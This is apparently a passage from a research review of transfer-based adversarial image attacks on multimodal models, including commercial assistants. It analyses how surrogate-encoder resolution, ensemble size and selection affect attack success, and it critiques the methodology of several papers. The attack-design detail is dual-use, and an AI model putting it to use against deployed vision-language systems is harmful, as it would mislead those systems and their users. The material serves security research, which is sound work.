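$$\text{overlap}(m,n)=\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert U_m^{\top}U_n\rVert_F^2,\qquad d=10$$

The value is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

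The paper defines $U_m$ as directions in the embedding space, but the formula can't work that way for every pair, because some of these encoders produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers and others of 1,280. Even when the lengths match, the coordinates of two separately trained encoders don't correspond. The paper's heat maps are labeled "score-subspace", which suggests that each column of $U_m$ holds the 1,000 pictures' scores along one direction. In that case the formula measures whether two encoders sort the same pictures in similar ways, and ten random lists of 1,000 scores should give an overlap of about 10/1,000 = 0.01.

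| Directions compared | Average overlap | Share of another encoder's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | 0.60 | 16.8% |
| Ten weakest | 0.12 | 0.4% |
| Ten random | 0.01 | 1.0% |

An overlap of 0.60 means that, on average, 60% of the variation in one encoder's ten main lists of scores can be rebuilt from the other encoder's lists. The encoders' scores largely match for the most prominent differences between pictures, but much less for the faint ones. This gives some support to VCP-Attack's design, because a perturbation confined to the leading directions is more likely to affect an encoder outside the ensemble. However, the attack's directions differ slightly from the measured ones because it computes them from each image's references.

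Eight such encoders are therefore far from independent tests of a perturbation, which may be why the last two added so little. They are not interchangeable either, since the ten strongest directions of one encoder explain only about a sixth of the variance in another's embeddings. The overlap varies considerably between pairs (standard deviation 0.15). Two of the 28 pairs have the same architecture and training data but different resolutions, and these presumably overlap more than most.

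The measurement includes no Base encoder, so it can't show whether large encoders agree with one another more than they agree with small ones. Adding B/32 and B/16 to the comparison would be easy, since it requires no attack and no queries to a commercial model. If their leading directions overlapped with bigG's by about 0.6 as well, an attacker could reach most of the shared structure with around a hundredth of the computation. A much lower overlap would be the first direct sign that large encoders share something that small ones lack.

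## Input resolution of the encoder and of the attacked model

Four of VCP-Attack's eight encoders accept images larger than 224 pixels, but none of its tests varied resolution alone. Such a test is hard to design because an attack involves three resolutions: the resolution of the image being changed, the surrogate encoder's input resolution, and the resolution at which the victim model processes the image. Wherever two of these differ, software has to resize the image, which can weaken or remove the perturbation.

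M-Attack and most of its successors shrink the source picture to 224 × 224 pixels and use encoders that accept that size. *Omni-Attack* instead changes each picture at its original size and resizes a copy for each encoder. The input resolution of open models is public, but commercial developers disclose little about how they process the images they receive.

### What resizing does to a perturbation

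Suppose an attack changes a 224-pixel picture with the help of an encoder that accepts 378 pixels. Software first enlarges the picture by a factor of 378/224 ≈ 1.69 per side. With $U$ for this enlargement and $\mathcal{L}$ for the attack's objective, the encoder receives $x'$, and the gradient passes back through the same operation:

$$x'=U(x+\delta),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta}=U^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x'}$$

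Enlarging fills in new pixels by blending their neighbours, so it adds no detail. Stripes one pixel wide become about 1.7 pixels wide, and the encoder never receives anything finer. The small picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values and the encoder's input has 428,652, so the perturbation can change that input along at most 35% of its independent directions.

However, each patch covers a smaller area of the original picture. A 14-pixel patch of the enlarged picture covers about 8.3 pixels per side of the original, compared with 14 when the encoder accepts 224 pixels. Raising an encoder's resolution therefore resembles giving it smaller patches.

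Shrinking a picture destroys more of the perturbation. For example, software could shrink an 896-pixel picture for a 224-pixel encoder by replacing each block of 4 × 4 pixels with its average. The table shows how much of a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16 would remain.

| Change within each 4 × 4 block | Change left after reduction |
|---|---|
| All 16 pixels raised by 16 | 16 |
| Each pixel raised or lowered by 16 at random | Typically about 4 |
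| Checkerboard of +16 and −16 | 0 |

An attack that uses this encoder gets the same gradient for all 16 pixels in a block, so it raises or lowers them together. The resulting coarse pattern survives if the victim also shrinks the picture to 224 pixels. A victim that processes all 896 pixels also receives the pattern, but it can detect finer detail that the attack does not use. Random crops reduce this effect somewhat by shifting the blocks from step to step.

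Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence of how sensitive finished perturbations are to such processing. They altered images made by their method, FRA-Attack, before submitting them to three commercial models. FRA-Attack uses M-Attack's three encoders, all at 224 pixels. The table shows the ASR in per cent on 100 pairs at a threshold of 0.5.

| Processing before submission | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
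|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 82 | 55 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 48 | 80 | 55 |
| Central 90% cropped, then enlarged to 224 pixels | 59 | 83 | 63 |
| Slight blur (Gaussian, σ = 0.5 pixels) | 3 | 29 | 22 |

Cropping and enlarging the image did not weaken the attack, although it stretched the picture by 11% and moved its content relative to the victim's patch grid. Blurring cut the average success rate from 60% to 18%, even though a blur of this strength leaves 57% of the contrast of one-pixel stripes and 79% of that of two-pixel stripes. In a separate test on these victims, Yuan and colleagues got 28% with half the perturbation budget and 4% with a quarter of it, so the blur did about as much damage as cutting the budget to between a quarter and a half. That is plausible if most of the useful perturbation consisted of patterns one pixel wide.

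The JPEG result doesn't fit this explanation well, because compression at quality 75 also discards much of the finest detail but made no clear difference. The actual blur may have been stronger than the stated setting. However, on four open models, Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered the average success of their PRAF-Attack from 89% to 70%.

### Omni-Attack's comparison of input sizes

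*Omni-Attack* (CVPR 2026) tests the surrogate's resolution most directly. Its preferred set contains two H/14 encoders and SigLIP SO400M/14, all with inputs well above 224 pixels. The supplement also lists three 224-pixel encoders of the same sizes, which appear only in ablations.

| Preferred encoder | Input resolution | 224-pixel counterpart | Same training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP H/14, DFN-5B | 378 | CLIP H/14, DFN-5B | Yes |
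| SigLIP SO400M/14 | 384 | SigLIP SO400M/14 | Yes |
| CLIPA H/14, DataComp-1B | 336 | MetaCLIP H/14 | No |

*Omni-Attack* reports that, with a perturbation budget of 8 (half the usual one), the preferred set of encoders succeeded 71.8% of the time on GPT-4.1, compared with 56.8% for three encoders at 224 pixels. This 15-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because even with only 300 test questions, its 95% interval would extend about 8 points either way.

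The ablation's label for the weaker set, "3 Small CLIP @224", doesn't make clear which encoders it contains. All the 224-pixel encoders listed in the supplement are large, so "small" presumably refers to their inputs. But the list is incomplete, since it omits an adversarially trained encoder that appears in another ablation. If the weaker set contained Base encoders, the 15-point difference would reflect encoder size as well as resolution.

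If the sets are the ones in the table, this is close to a controlled comparison. Patch size and encoder size stay the same in all three pairs, and training data stays the same in two of them. The third pair's change between CLIPA and MetaCLIP could explain part of the difference. Replacing one of the preferred encoders with DINOv2 lowered success by 6 points, but MetaCLIP is much more like CLIPA than DINOv2 is, so the change in the third pair alone probably lowered success by less.

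Six encoders together reached 71.9%, about the same as the preferred three. If the three added encoders were the 224-pixel versions of those three, adding low-resolution encoders to the high-resolution ones contributed almost nothing.

Input resolution still explains only a small part of *Omni-Attack*'s lead over earlier work. On the same questions and with the same budget, M-Attack succeeded 2.8% of the time, 69 percentage points below *Omni-Attack*. Using *Omni-Attack*'s method with 224-pixel encoders accounts for 54 points of that gap, and moving to higher resolution accounts for the other 15. The 54 points also partly reflect a difference in encoders, because M-Attack uses two Base encoders.

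### Possible reasons for the gain

*Omni-Attack* attributes the gain to high-resolution encoders more closely matching those inside multimodal models. This is reasonable, since many open multimodal models use inputs of 336 pixels or more, but the ablation doesn't test it. The only victim is GPT-4.1, whose encoder is private, and results on one victim can't show whether the best surrogate resolution depends on the victim's resolution.

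The size of the perturbed picture could also be the cause. *Omni-Attack* works on pictures at their original size, and a 224-pixel encoder discards more detail from a large picture than a 378-pixel encoder does. In M-Attack's usual set-up, the source picture is only 224 pixels per side, so a 378-pixel encoder would receive an enlarged copy with no extra detail. The encoder's smaller patches might still help, but the gain could well be less than 15 points.

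If the gain came from smaller patches relative to the picture, it should be smaller on Claude 3.7, which responded mainly to coarse patches in earlier tests. *Omni-Attack* did much worse on Claude 3.7 than on GPT-4.1, with 15.5% against 71.8% at a budget of 8, and 46.8% against 80.1% at the usual budget of 16. No matching result exists for the 224-pixel encoders on Claude, so the effect of resolution on that model is unknown.

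The 46.8% is still surprising, because all three of *Omni-Attack*'s encoders have 14-pixel patches, and encoder pairs without a B/32 had mostly failed on Claude 3.7. But the tasks differ, and many of the questions are multiple-choice, so a perturbation that only hides the right answer will sometimes lead the model to pick the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Random noise almost never succeeded on Claude 3.7, but it hides a picture's content less effectively than an optimised perturbation.

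### A stricter definition of success

*Omni-Attack* counts only questions that the victim answers correctly when the picture is clean. With $x_i=1$ for such a question and $y_i=1$ if the victim gives the specified wrong answer to the perturbed picture, the success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i}$$

*Omni-Attack* uses a language model to judge whether a picture description fits the original category, the target category, both or neither. Only "target" counts as a success. In one example, the attack perturbed a photograph of a memorial plaque with a freight car as the target, and the attacked model described a graffiti-covered freight car next to a panel about the history of a church. Earlier scoring methods would have accepted this description, but here it counted as a failure because the plaque was still recognisable.

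Under this rule, earlier attacks scored far lower than in their original papers. The rule matters for resolution because a high-resolution victim model might well describe both subjects, one from the picture's coarse content and the other from the perturbation. A similarity score could hide such mixed descriptions. The input-size ablation used the questions rather than the descriptions, so it cannot show whether higher-resolution surrogates make mixed descriptions rarer.

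### Pictures that contain text

Resolution should matter more when the attacked model has to read text in the image. On a scanned page 1,500 pixels tall, letters 30 pixels high shrink to 4.5 pixels at an input resolution of 224 and to 7.6 pixels at 378. An encoder can barely distinguish letters at the smaller size, so its gradient contains little information about how to turn one word into another.

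*Omni-Attack* had much less success on text, even with its high-resolution encoders. The table shows the ASR in per cent at a budget of 8.

| Victim | Questions about pictures | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 67.1 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 65.8 | 22.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.9 | 4.3 |

*Omni-Attack* gives two reasons unrelated to resolution. CLIP encoders are poor at reading, and black text on white paper leaves little room for change, because a white pixel cannot become brighter or a black one darker. There appears to be no comparison of input sizes for the text questions, so the expected benefit of high-resolution encoders on those questions is still an assumption.

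Another ablation, reported in the *Omni-Attack* supplement, gives indirect evidence about the effect of resolution. For text questions, *Omni-Attack* normally changes only the words that matter for the answer and a narrow margin around them. At a budget of 16, this worked 38.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 19.5% on Claude 3.5. When the attack could change the whole picture, the rates fell to 1.5% and 0%. If the encoder receives only the selected area, the letters fill far more of its input, which amounts to a large increase in resolution. But the restriction also keeps the attack from placing the new text somewhere irrelevant, which is the only explanation the supplement offers.

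Smaller changes to the area made little difference. The rate on GPT-4o was 36.5% with a margin four times as wide and 38.3% with no margin. For a line of text 200 pixels wide and 40 pixels high, the selected area would be 360 pixels wide with the widest margin and 200 with none, so the letters would reach the encoder at nearly twice the size without a margin. Letter size therefore does not seem critical within this range, if the encoder receives only the selected area.

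### PRAF-Attack's coarse-to-fine targets

The progressive resolution processing step in PRAF-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, changes the amount of detail in the target image, not the resolution of any encoder. For the first third of the attack, the target is a 56 × 56 image enlarged to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a block. The second third uses 112 × 112 pixels, and the last third uses the full target. The surrogates are M-Attack's three encoders plus DINOv2 B and the open multimodal model InternVL3-1B.

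Wang and colleagues argue that a detailed target leads the attack towards fine patterns that matter only to the surrogates, and that starting with a coarse target should establish the main shapes first. They tested this by running the attack with the full target throughout. The table shows the ASR in per cent on 100 pairs at a threshold of 0.5.

| Victim | Coarse-to-fine target | Full target throughout | Difference (points) |
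|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 94 | 93 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 | 76 | 69 | 7 |
| Average | 81.4 | 77.6 | 3.8 |

All five differences favour the coarse-to-fine target, but they come from the same 100 pairs and none is convincing alone. The coarse-to-fine target probably helps a little, but much less than another part of PRAF-Attack, the matching of selected intermediate layers of each encoder. Removing that matching lowered the average by 18.6 points.

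The benefit probably does not come from removing fine detail either. Repeating pixels in blocks creates sharp edges that the original target did not have, and these edges are themselves fine detail. Smooth interpolation would remove fine detail more thoroughly, but Wang and colleagues found that it worked less well, which they attribute to blurred outlines. Changing the target during the attack may instead help in the same way as random crops, by making the perturbation less dependent on one exact image.

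The method performed poorly on targets full of small text, especially when the source picture had strong black-and-white textures. At 56 × 56 pixels, small text is illegible, so the first third of the attack can match only the general layout of a page.

### How victims process a small picture

Some multimodal models resize every picture to a fixed resolution, which is 336 × 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5 and 896 × 896 for Gemma 3. InternVL3 cuts large pictures into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and enlarges a small picture to fill one tile. Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL process pictures at close to their native resolution, so a larger picture produces more patches.

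A 224-pixel perturbed image therefore reaches these models at very different sizes. The table combines M-Attack results from Wang and colleagues and from Yuan and colleagues, who used matching set-ups with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. Kimi-K2.5 is a later model that also uses native resolution.

| Victim | Usual treatment of a 224-pixel picture | M-Attack's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | Enlarged 1.5 times | 66.6 |
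| InternVL3.5-14B | Enlarged 2 times | 63.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | Enlarged 2 times | 43.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Enlarged 4 times | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Native size | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Native size | 51.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Native size | 39.4 |

Yuan and colleagues do not explain why Gemma 3 stands out. One reason may be that it enlarges the picture. Each of its 14-pixel patches covers only 3.5 pixels of the original, so a pattern that filled one patch of a surrogate is spread over 16 or more patches of Gemma 3. Among the models that enlarge the picture, attack success does fall as the enlargement grows.

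The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. The native-resolution models do not enlarge the picture, yet they were harder to attack than LLaVA. The two InternVL models differ by 20 points even though they enlarge it equally. LLaVA may instead be easy to attack because its encoder is a version of OpenAI's CLIP L/14 and so is closely related to the surrogates.

The scoring may also have inflated Gemma's figure. AttackVLM scored 16% on Gemma but at most 1% on every other victim that Yuan and colleagues tested. Gemma apparently describes perturbed pictures and target images in similar terms even when an attack fails, so M-Attack's real success rate could be even lower than 18.9%. Jia and colleagues also found M-Attack weakest on Gemma 3 among their open victims, so one team's error is unlikely to explain the low success rate.

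The phrase "native resolution" can also be misleading, because Qwen2.5-VL's software enlarges pictures below a minimum size that users can change. Two teams could therefore attack the same model with the same pictures at different effective resolutions without reporting the difference.

### Attacks on models with unlike encoders

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) studied why perturbations made on one encoder often fail on multimodal models built around another. Its attacks are untargeted, so any wrong description of the picture by the victim model counts as a success. The average perturbation budget was 8. The table compares the paper's method with VT-Attack, the best of the earlier methods tested, with CLIP L/14 as the surrogate.

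| Victim | Usual treatment of pictures | VT-Attack's ASR (%) | Grounding-Driven Attack's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Resized to a fixed size | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| InternVL3 | Fixed-size tiles | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native size | 31.4 | 39.0 |

Both attacks worked best on LLaVA. Results on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 were almost the same although the two models handle resolution differently, so there is no sign that native resolution protects a model. Zhang and colleagues report that their method also transferred to Kimi-VL better than earlier attacks did.

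These comparisons do not isolate the effect of resolution from that of architecture. The victims differ in their training data, image encoders, language models and the components connecting the last two. Native resolution could make Qwen2.5-VL harder to attack while some other property makes it easier, and the table would not separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation other than resolution. They compared the regions of a picture that matter most to different models, taking the top 20% of patches for each. The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP L/14 (shared area divided by combined area) was only 0.112. Two random selections of 20% would overlap by about 0.111, so the agreement was no better than chance, even though LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP L/14. Because the two models are so closely related, a difference in input size can hardly be the main cause of the mismatch.

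The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when Zhang and colleagues selected the regions most relevant to a caption of the picture, so their attack concentrates the perturbation on those regions. This approach could work at any resolution, but they did not vary the resolution.

### Separating resolution from everything else

The 15-point gain on GPT-4.1 is the only result that comes close to measuring the effect of a surrogate's resolution, and it covers one victim, one attack method and half the usual budget. The claim that high-resolution surrogates help because victims have high-resolution encoders is an inference from that result. The only evidence on the effect of the victim's resolution comes from comparisons between whole models.

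The missing experiments on the surrogate side would be fairly simple. Researchers could attack with the DFN-trained H/14 alone, at 224 and 378 pixels, using source pictures of 224 and 896 pixels at each resolution. If the higher-resolution encoder helped only with the larger pictures, its advantage would come from detail that the smaller encoder input discards. If it helped equally with both, the more likely causes would be its smaller patches relative to the picture or its additional training.

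With a native-resolution model such as Qwen2.5-VL, researchers could vary the attacked model's input resolution while keeping its architecture fixed. They could take one set of images already perturbed at 224 pixels, enlarge copies to 336, 448 and 896 pixels, and submit every version to the same model. A steep fall in attack success at 896 pixels would support enlargement as the reason for Gemma 3's low rates. Researchers would also need to test the clean images at each size, since enlargement alone may change how the model describes an image.

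## How success grows with the number of encoders

Adding encoders improved VCP-Attack and *Omni-Attack* modestly at best. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested much larger sets, with up to 64 models, and found that success grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates.

### Surrogates as training examples

When developers train a model, they fit its parameters to a set of examples and hope that it will also work on new ones. In a transfer attack, the attacker fits pixel values to a set of surrogates and hopes that the picture will also mislead a new model. The surrogates correspond to the training examples and the victim to the test. Language models improve predictably with more training data, so Liu and colleagues asked whether attacks improve predictably with more surrogates. For $T$ surrogates, they fitted

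$$\text{ASR}=\alpha\log T+C$$

Since $\log 1=0$, $C$ is the success rate with one surrogate. Doubling the number adds

$$\alpha\log(2T)-\alpha\log T=\alpha\log 2$$

whatever $T$ is. Going from one surrogate to two should therefore help as much as going from 32 to 64, although the second step takes 32 additional models. In a large set, one more surrogate adds only about $\alpha/T$.

The law cannot hold near a 100% success rate, because a logarithm grows without limit. For example, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time with one surrogate and gains 10 percentage points per doubling would reach 70% with 64 surrogates, 100% with 512 and an impossible 110% with 1,024, so the gain per doubling must shrink before then.

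Liu and colleagues chose perturbation budgets that avoided this ceiling. They used a budget of 8 for most of the scaling experiments, and only 2 for an easier attack in which any wrong label counts as success, because the success rate would otherwise have quickly reached 100%. Other curves would fit a middle range of success rates about as well. For example, if each doubling of the number of encoders multiplied the odds of success by a constant, the success rate would follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight between 20% and 80%.

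The data are too limited to distinguish between these possibilities. Each line is fitted to only seven set sizes, from 1 to 64, and the measured rates typically lie 5 or 6 points from the line. With 100 images per target, sampling error alone could explain most of that scatter.

### What the theorem covers

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about large ensembles. Let $\hat x$ be the perturbed picture with the lowest average loss on the $T$ surrogates, $x^*$ the one with the lowest average loss over all possible models, and $L$ that second average. If the surrogates are independent draws from the same population of models, and the loss is the cross-entropy usual for classifiers, then for large $T$ the expected shortfall is about

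$$L(\hat x)-L(x^*)\approx\frac{D}{2T}$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values in the picture. Doubling the surrogates halves the shortfall, which is a different pattern from the fitted law's constant gain per doubling. The theorem also doesn't promise success, since even $x^*$ may fail on many models if the budget is small.

The formula is of little use for realistic numbers of surrogates. A 224×224-pixel picture has 150,528 colour values, so 64 surrogates would give a shortfall of 1,176, while the losses in the experiments lie between 0 and about 10. Reducing the shortfall to 1 would take about 75,000 surrogates. The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best picture, which need not be true when the budget stops pixels from changing further.

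Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not independent draws, because all are public classifiers trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem as a sign that attacks should converge, but not as a derivation of the logarithmic law. They also chose victim models with different architectures from the surrogates. If the surrogates share a weakness that the victim lacks, adding more surrogates of the same kind will not correct the perturbation.

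### From 64 classifiers to 12 CLIP encoders

The 64 classifiers come from 26 families, from the early AlexNet to several vision transformers. The attacks tried to make seven other classifiers label a picture as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. Going from one surrogate to 64 raised success by more than 30 points. Liu and colleagues also tested the perturbations on three open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. All three resisted attacks made with few surrogates. The gain from each doubling of surrogates differed widely between them, so no single figure applies to every victim.

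For commercial models they replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP-type encoders and matched embeddings instead of labels.

| Encoder | Parameters (image encoder only) | Patch size | Versions in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 88 million | 32 | LAION-2B, DataComp-1B |
| B/16 | 86 million | 16 | LAION-2B, DataComp-1B |
| L/14 | 304 million | 14 | OpenAI, LAION-2B, DataComp-1B |
| SigLIP SO400M/14 | 428 million | 14 | WebLI |
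| H/14 | 632 million | 14 | LAION-2B |
| g/14 | 1.01 billion | 14 | LAION-2B |
| bigG/14 | 1.84 billion | 14 | LAION-2B |
| ConvNeXt Large | about 200 million | none (convolutional) | LAION-2B |

The set covers every size class from B to bigG. Seven of the 12 have 14-pixel patches, and seven learned from LAION-2B.

The next table shows how often the victims' descriptions mentioned the target object, in per cent. The averages are over the five objects.

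| Victim | Average, budget 8 | Average, budget 16 | Lowest and highest object, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 86 | 52 and 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 86 | 55 and 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 73 | 42 and 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 78 | 50 and 92 |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47 | 84 | 53 and 95 |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58 | 86 | 54 and 98 |

The paper's headline success rate of more than 90% on GPT-4o holds for cats, ships and birds, but not for deer (89%) or cars (52%). Cars were the hardest object on every victim model. Doubling the budget raised success rates by 28 to 46 percentage points, so results for different ensemble sizes are comparable only at the same budget.

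The 73% on Claude 3.5 is far above M-Attack's results on that model, but the scoring is much more lenient. A description counts as a success if it mentions a cat once, even if it is mainly about the original picture. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter score that rejects descriptions mentioning noise or manipulation, which gave rates about 10 points lower at a budget of 8.

The paper reports that the logarithmic law still held on commercial models under the stricter score. But going from one encoder to 12 is fewer than four doublings, so this check covers a much shorter range than the one with classifiers.

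### Why averaging many gradients can stall

With many surrogates, averaging their gradients can fail. If $g_j$ is the gradient from surrogate $j$, scaled to length 1, and $c$ is the average cosine similarity between two of them, then

$$\Big\lVert\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}g_j\Big\rVert^2=c+\frac{1-c}{T}$$

Gradients that agree perfectly ($c=1$) keep their full length when averaged. If they are perpendicular ($c=0$), the average is only $1/\sqrt T$ as long, or an eighth for $T=64$ surrogates. The gradients of real classifiers are nearly perpendicular. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.006 between the gradients of different classifiers.

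Liu and colleagues call this gradient conflict. In their tests of MI-FGSM, a standard averaging method with momentum, the combined gradient shrank towards zero as they added models, and the attack stopped making progress. MI-FGSM rescales the gradient and uses only its sign at each pixel, so shrinking alone should not stop the attack. The more likely cause is that the surrogates' gradients almost cancel out at many pixels, so small differences between them decide the sign.

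To reduce the conflict between surrogates, Liu and colleagues combined an existing method, the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), with random alterations to the picture's frequencies. CWA takes a small step for one surrogate, then a step for the next from the updated picture, and so on through the whole set. It then moves the picture in the direction of the total change, which favours changes that suit several surrogates at once. MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but by less, and Liu and colleagues found the logarithmic pattern only with methods that reduce the conflict.

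Plain averaging does not always stall, though. Yang and colleagues used the same momentum method and raised the success rate from 72.6% with four classifiers to 93.2% with 20. They counted any wrong label as a success, which may be easier to achieve across many surrogates at once than one particular wrong label.

Reducing conflict between surrogates' gradients seems to help little when the set is small. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports a benchmark with four surrogates in which plain averaging succeeded 66.8% of the time and SVRE, a method designed to reduce differences between the gradients, succeeded 66.2% of the time. Most attacks on commercial models use three or four encoders, so gradient conflict is probably a minor concern for them.

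### Number and variety rise together

The logarithmic law describes the effect of adding randomly chosen models, which changes both the number and the variety of models. The 64 classifiers on the list come from 26 families. A random set of 8 contains about 7 families on average, a set of 16 about 11, and a set of 32 about 18. An attack with 32 surrogates might therefore do better than one with 8 because it has more models or because it has more kinds of model.

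Larger random sets of CLIP encoders are also more likely to include any particular kind of encoder. Only two of the 12 encoders, both B/32s, have 32-pixel patches. The chance of including at least one of them is 17% with one encoder, 45% with three and 77% with six. If only attacks using coarse-patch encoders transferred to a victim model, the average success rate would rise with the size of the set, even if the other encoders added nothing. The same could happen with the three largest encoders, H, g and bigG, since the chance of including at least one rises from 25% with one encoder to 91% with six.

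Liu and colleagues note that results for small sets varied greatly with the choice of models. On Claude 3.7, success rates for Zhao and colleagues' pairs of encoders ranged from 5% to 70%, a wider gap than several doublings of the number of encoders would normally produce. Their four-encoder mixtures don't separate the effect of adding encoders from the effect of which encoders are used, since they had both more encoders and more patch sizes than the pairs.

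The attack method can matter more than the number of encoders. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's average success fell from 81.4% with three encoders to 60.0% with one, but the single-encoder version still beat FOA-Attack with three (46.2%). A faster version of O-Attack with three encoders also did slightly better than another attack with six.

Within one method, more surrogates usually help. Every attack tested in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) improved as the number of classifiers rose from four to six to eight. To test the law without the confound, researchers could compare, for example, eight models from one family with eight from different families. They could then double the number within one family and see whether the gain per doubling is smaller.

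Yang and colleagues separated the number of models used at each step from the number used over the whole attack. They drew four classifiers at random from a pool of 20 at every step. The table shows the average ASR in per cent with the momentum method.

| Classifiers at each step | Classifiers over the whole attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 4 | 72.6 |
| 4 drawn at random | about 18 of 20 | 88.4 |
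| All 20 | 20 | 93.2 |

Changing the four at every step gave about three quarters of the benefit of the full pool with a fifth of the computation. With seven other attack methods, it gave 40% to 72% of the benefit. Yang and colleagues also saw the gains level off as the number of models approached 20, much sooner than in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The pool may have run out of new kinds of model, since all 20 were convolutional networks. Another possible reason is that their attack was easier and its success rate was closer to 100%.

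### X-Transfer's choice of encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, applied the same idea to CLIP encoders, but replaced the random draw with a rule. X-Transfer computes a single pattern that is meant to disrupt any picture, with a budget of 12. In its main version, the pattern only has to move each picture's embedding away from where it was. At each step, the attack scores every encoder in the pool and uses those with the highest scores:

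$$\text{score}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between clean and perturbed pictures on encoder $i$, so it is high when the pattern has little effect on that encoder. $n_i$ counts how often the attack has used encoder $i$, and $n$ is the total for all encoders. The second term is large for encoders that the attack has rarely used. The rule therefore mostly selects the encoders that are hardest to mislead, but occasionally selects the others in case their similarity has changed.

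| | Base pool | Mid pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders in the pool | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Encoders used at each step | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Convolutional networks | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Base transformers, 32-pixel patches | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Base transformers, 16-pixel patches | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| L/14 and SO400M/14 transformers | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| H/14 and larger transformers | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other designs | 0 | 0 | 9 |

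The pool names refer to the number of encoders, not their size. But only the Large pool contains transformers of class H or above, so moving from Mid to Large adds big encoders as well as more encoders.

Huang and colleagues measured success as the share of a victim's normal score that the pattern removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%. The first row of the table averages their results over nine CLIP encoders and eight classification datasets. The other two rows average their results for four open multimodal models: OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2.

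| Task | One encoder | Base pool (16) | Mid pool (32) | Large pool (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by CLIP encoders | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Captions for COCO pictures | 18.7 | 32.2 | 37.2 | 43.9 |
| Questions about pictures (OK-VQA) | 16.8 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |

Under the logarithmic law, the last two doublings would produce equal gains. On classification, the gains were 4.4 and then 2.0 points, partly because some datasets were already close to 100%. On questions, they were 7.1 and then 0.1 points, even though success rates were far below 100%. On captions, the gain rose from 5.0 to 6.7 points.

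Part of the late gain on captions may come from adding a surrogate encoder similar to the ones in some target models. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use a g/14 image encoder from the EVA-CLIP family, and only the Large pool contains another EVA encoder of about that size. BLIP-2 had the largest increase on captions, from 52.9% to 64.1%. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose by 5 to 6 points on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use OpenAI's L/14.

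The number of encoders used at each step also grows from pool to pool, but this probably has little effect on success. With the Base pool, using one encoder per step did about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. Recognisable shapes in the perturbations also became clearer with larger pools, but not with more encoders per step.

### Whether X-Transfer favours large encoders

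X-Transfer somewhat favours large encoders. The ten encoders it selected most often from the Large pool are mostly vision transformers, and Huang and colleagues single out H/14 encoders trained on MetaCLIP or DFN-5B data. They argue that large encoders with a lot of training data generalise better and are therefore harder to mislead. L/14 was the architecture selected most often, but mainly because the pool contains so many versions of it. Only two of the top ten encoders were L/14. Training data also varied across the ten, and included DataComp and the Merged-2B collection used for EVA encoders.

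An encoder that is hard to mislead is not necessarily a good surrogate. When Huang and colleagues used one architecture at a time, attacks made with Base transformers transferred somewhat better than the others, but none transferred well. X-Transfer's selection rule also compares raw similarities across encoders with different baselines, so it could be selecting some encoders often because their baselines are high, not because they are robust.

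The selection rule contributed little. With the Base pool, random selection reached 66.9% on classification and the full rule reached 69.2%, while a single fixed encoder reached 48.4%. Almost nine tenths of the improvement over one encoder therefore came from having a varied pool, without any preference for particular members. The Base pool had no H/14 encoders. Repeating the test with the Large pool, with and without its ten largest transformers, would show whether the preference for H/14 improves the attack.

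## Adding another CLIP encoder or one trained differently

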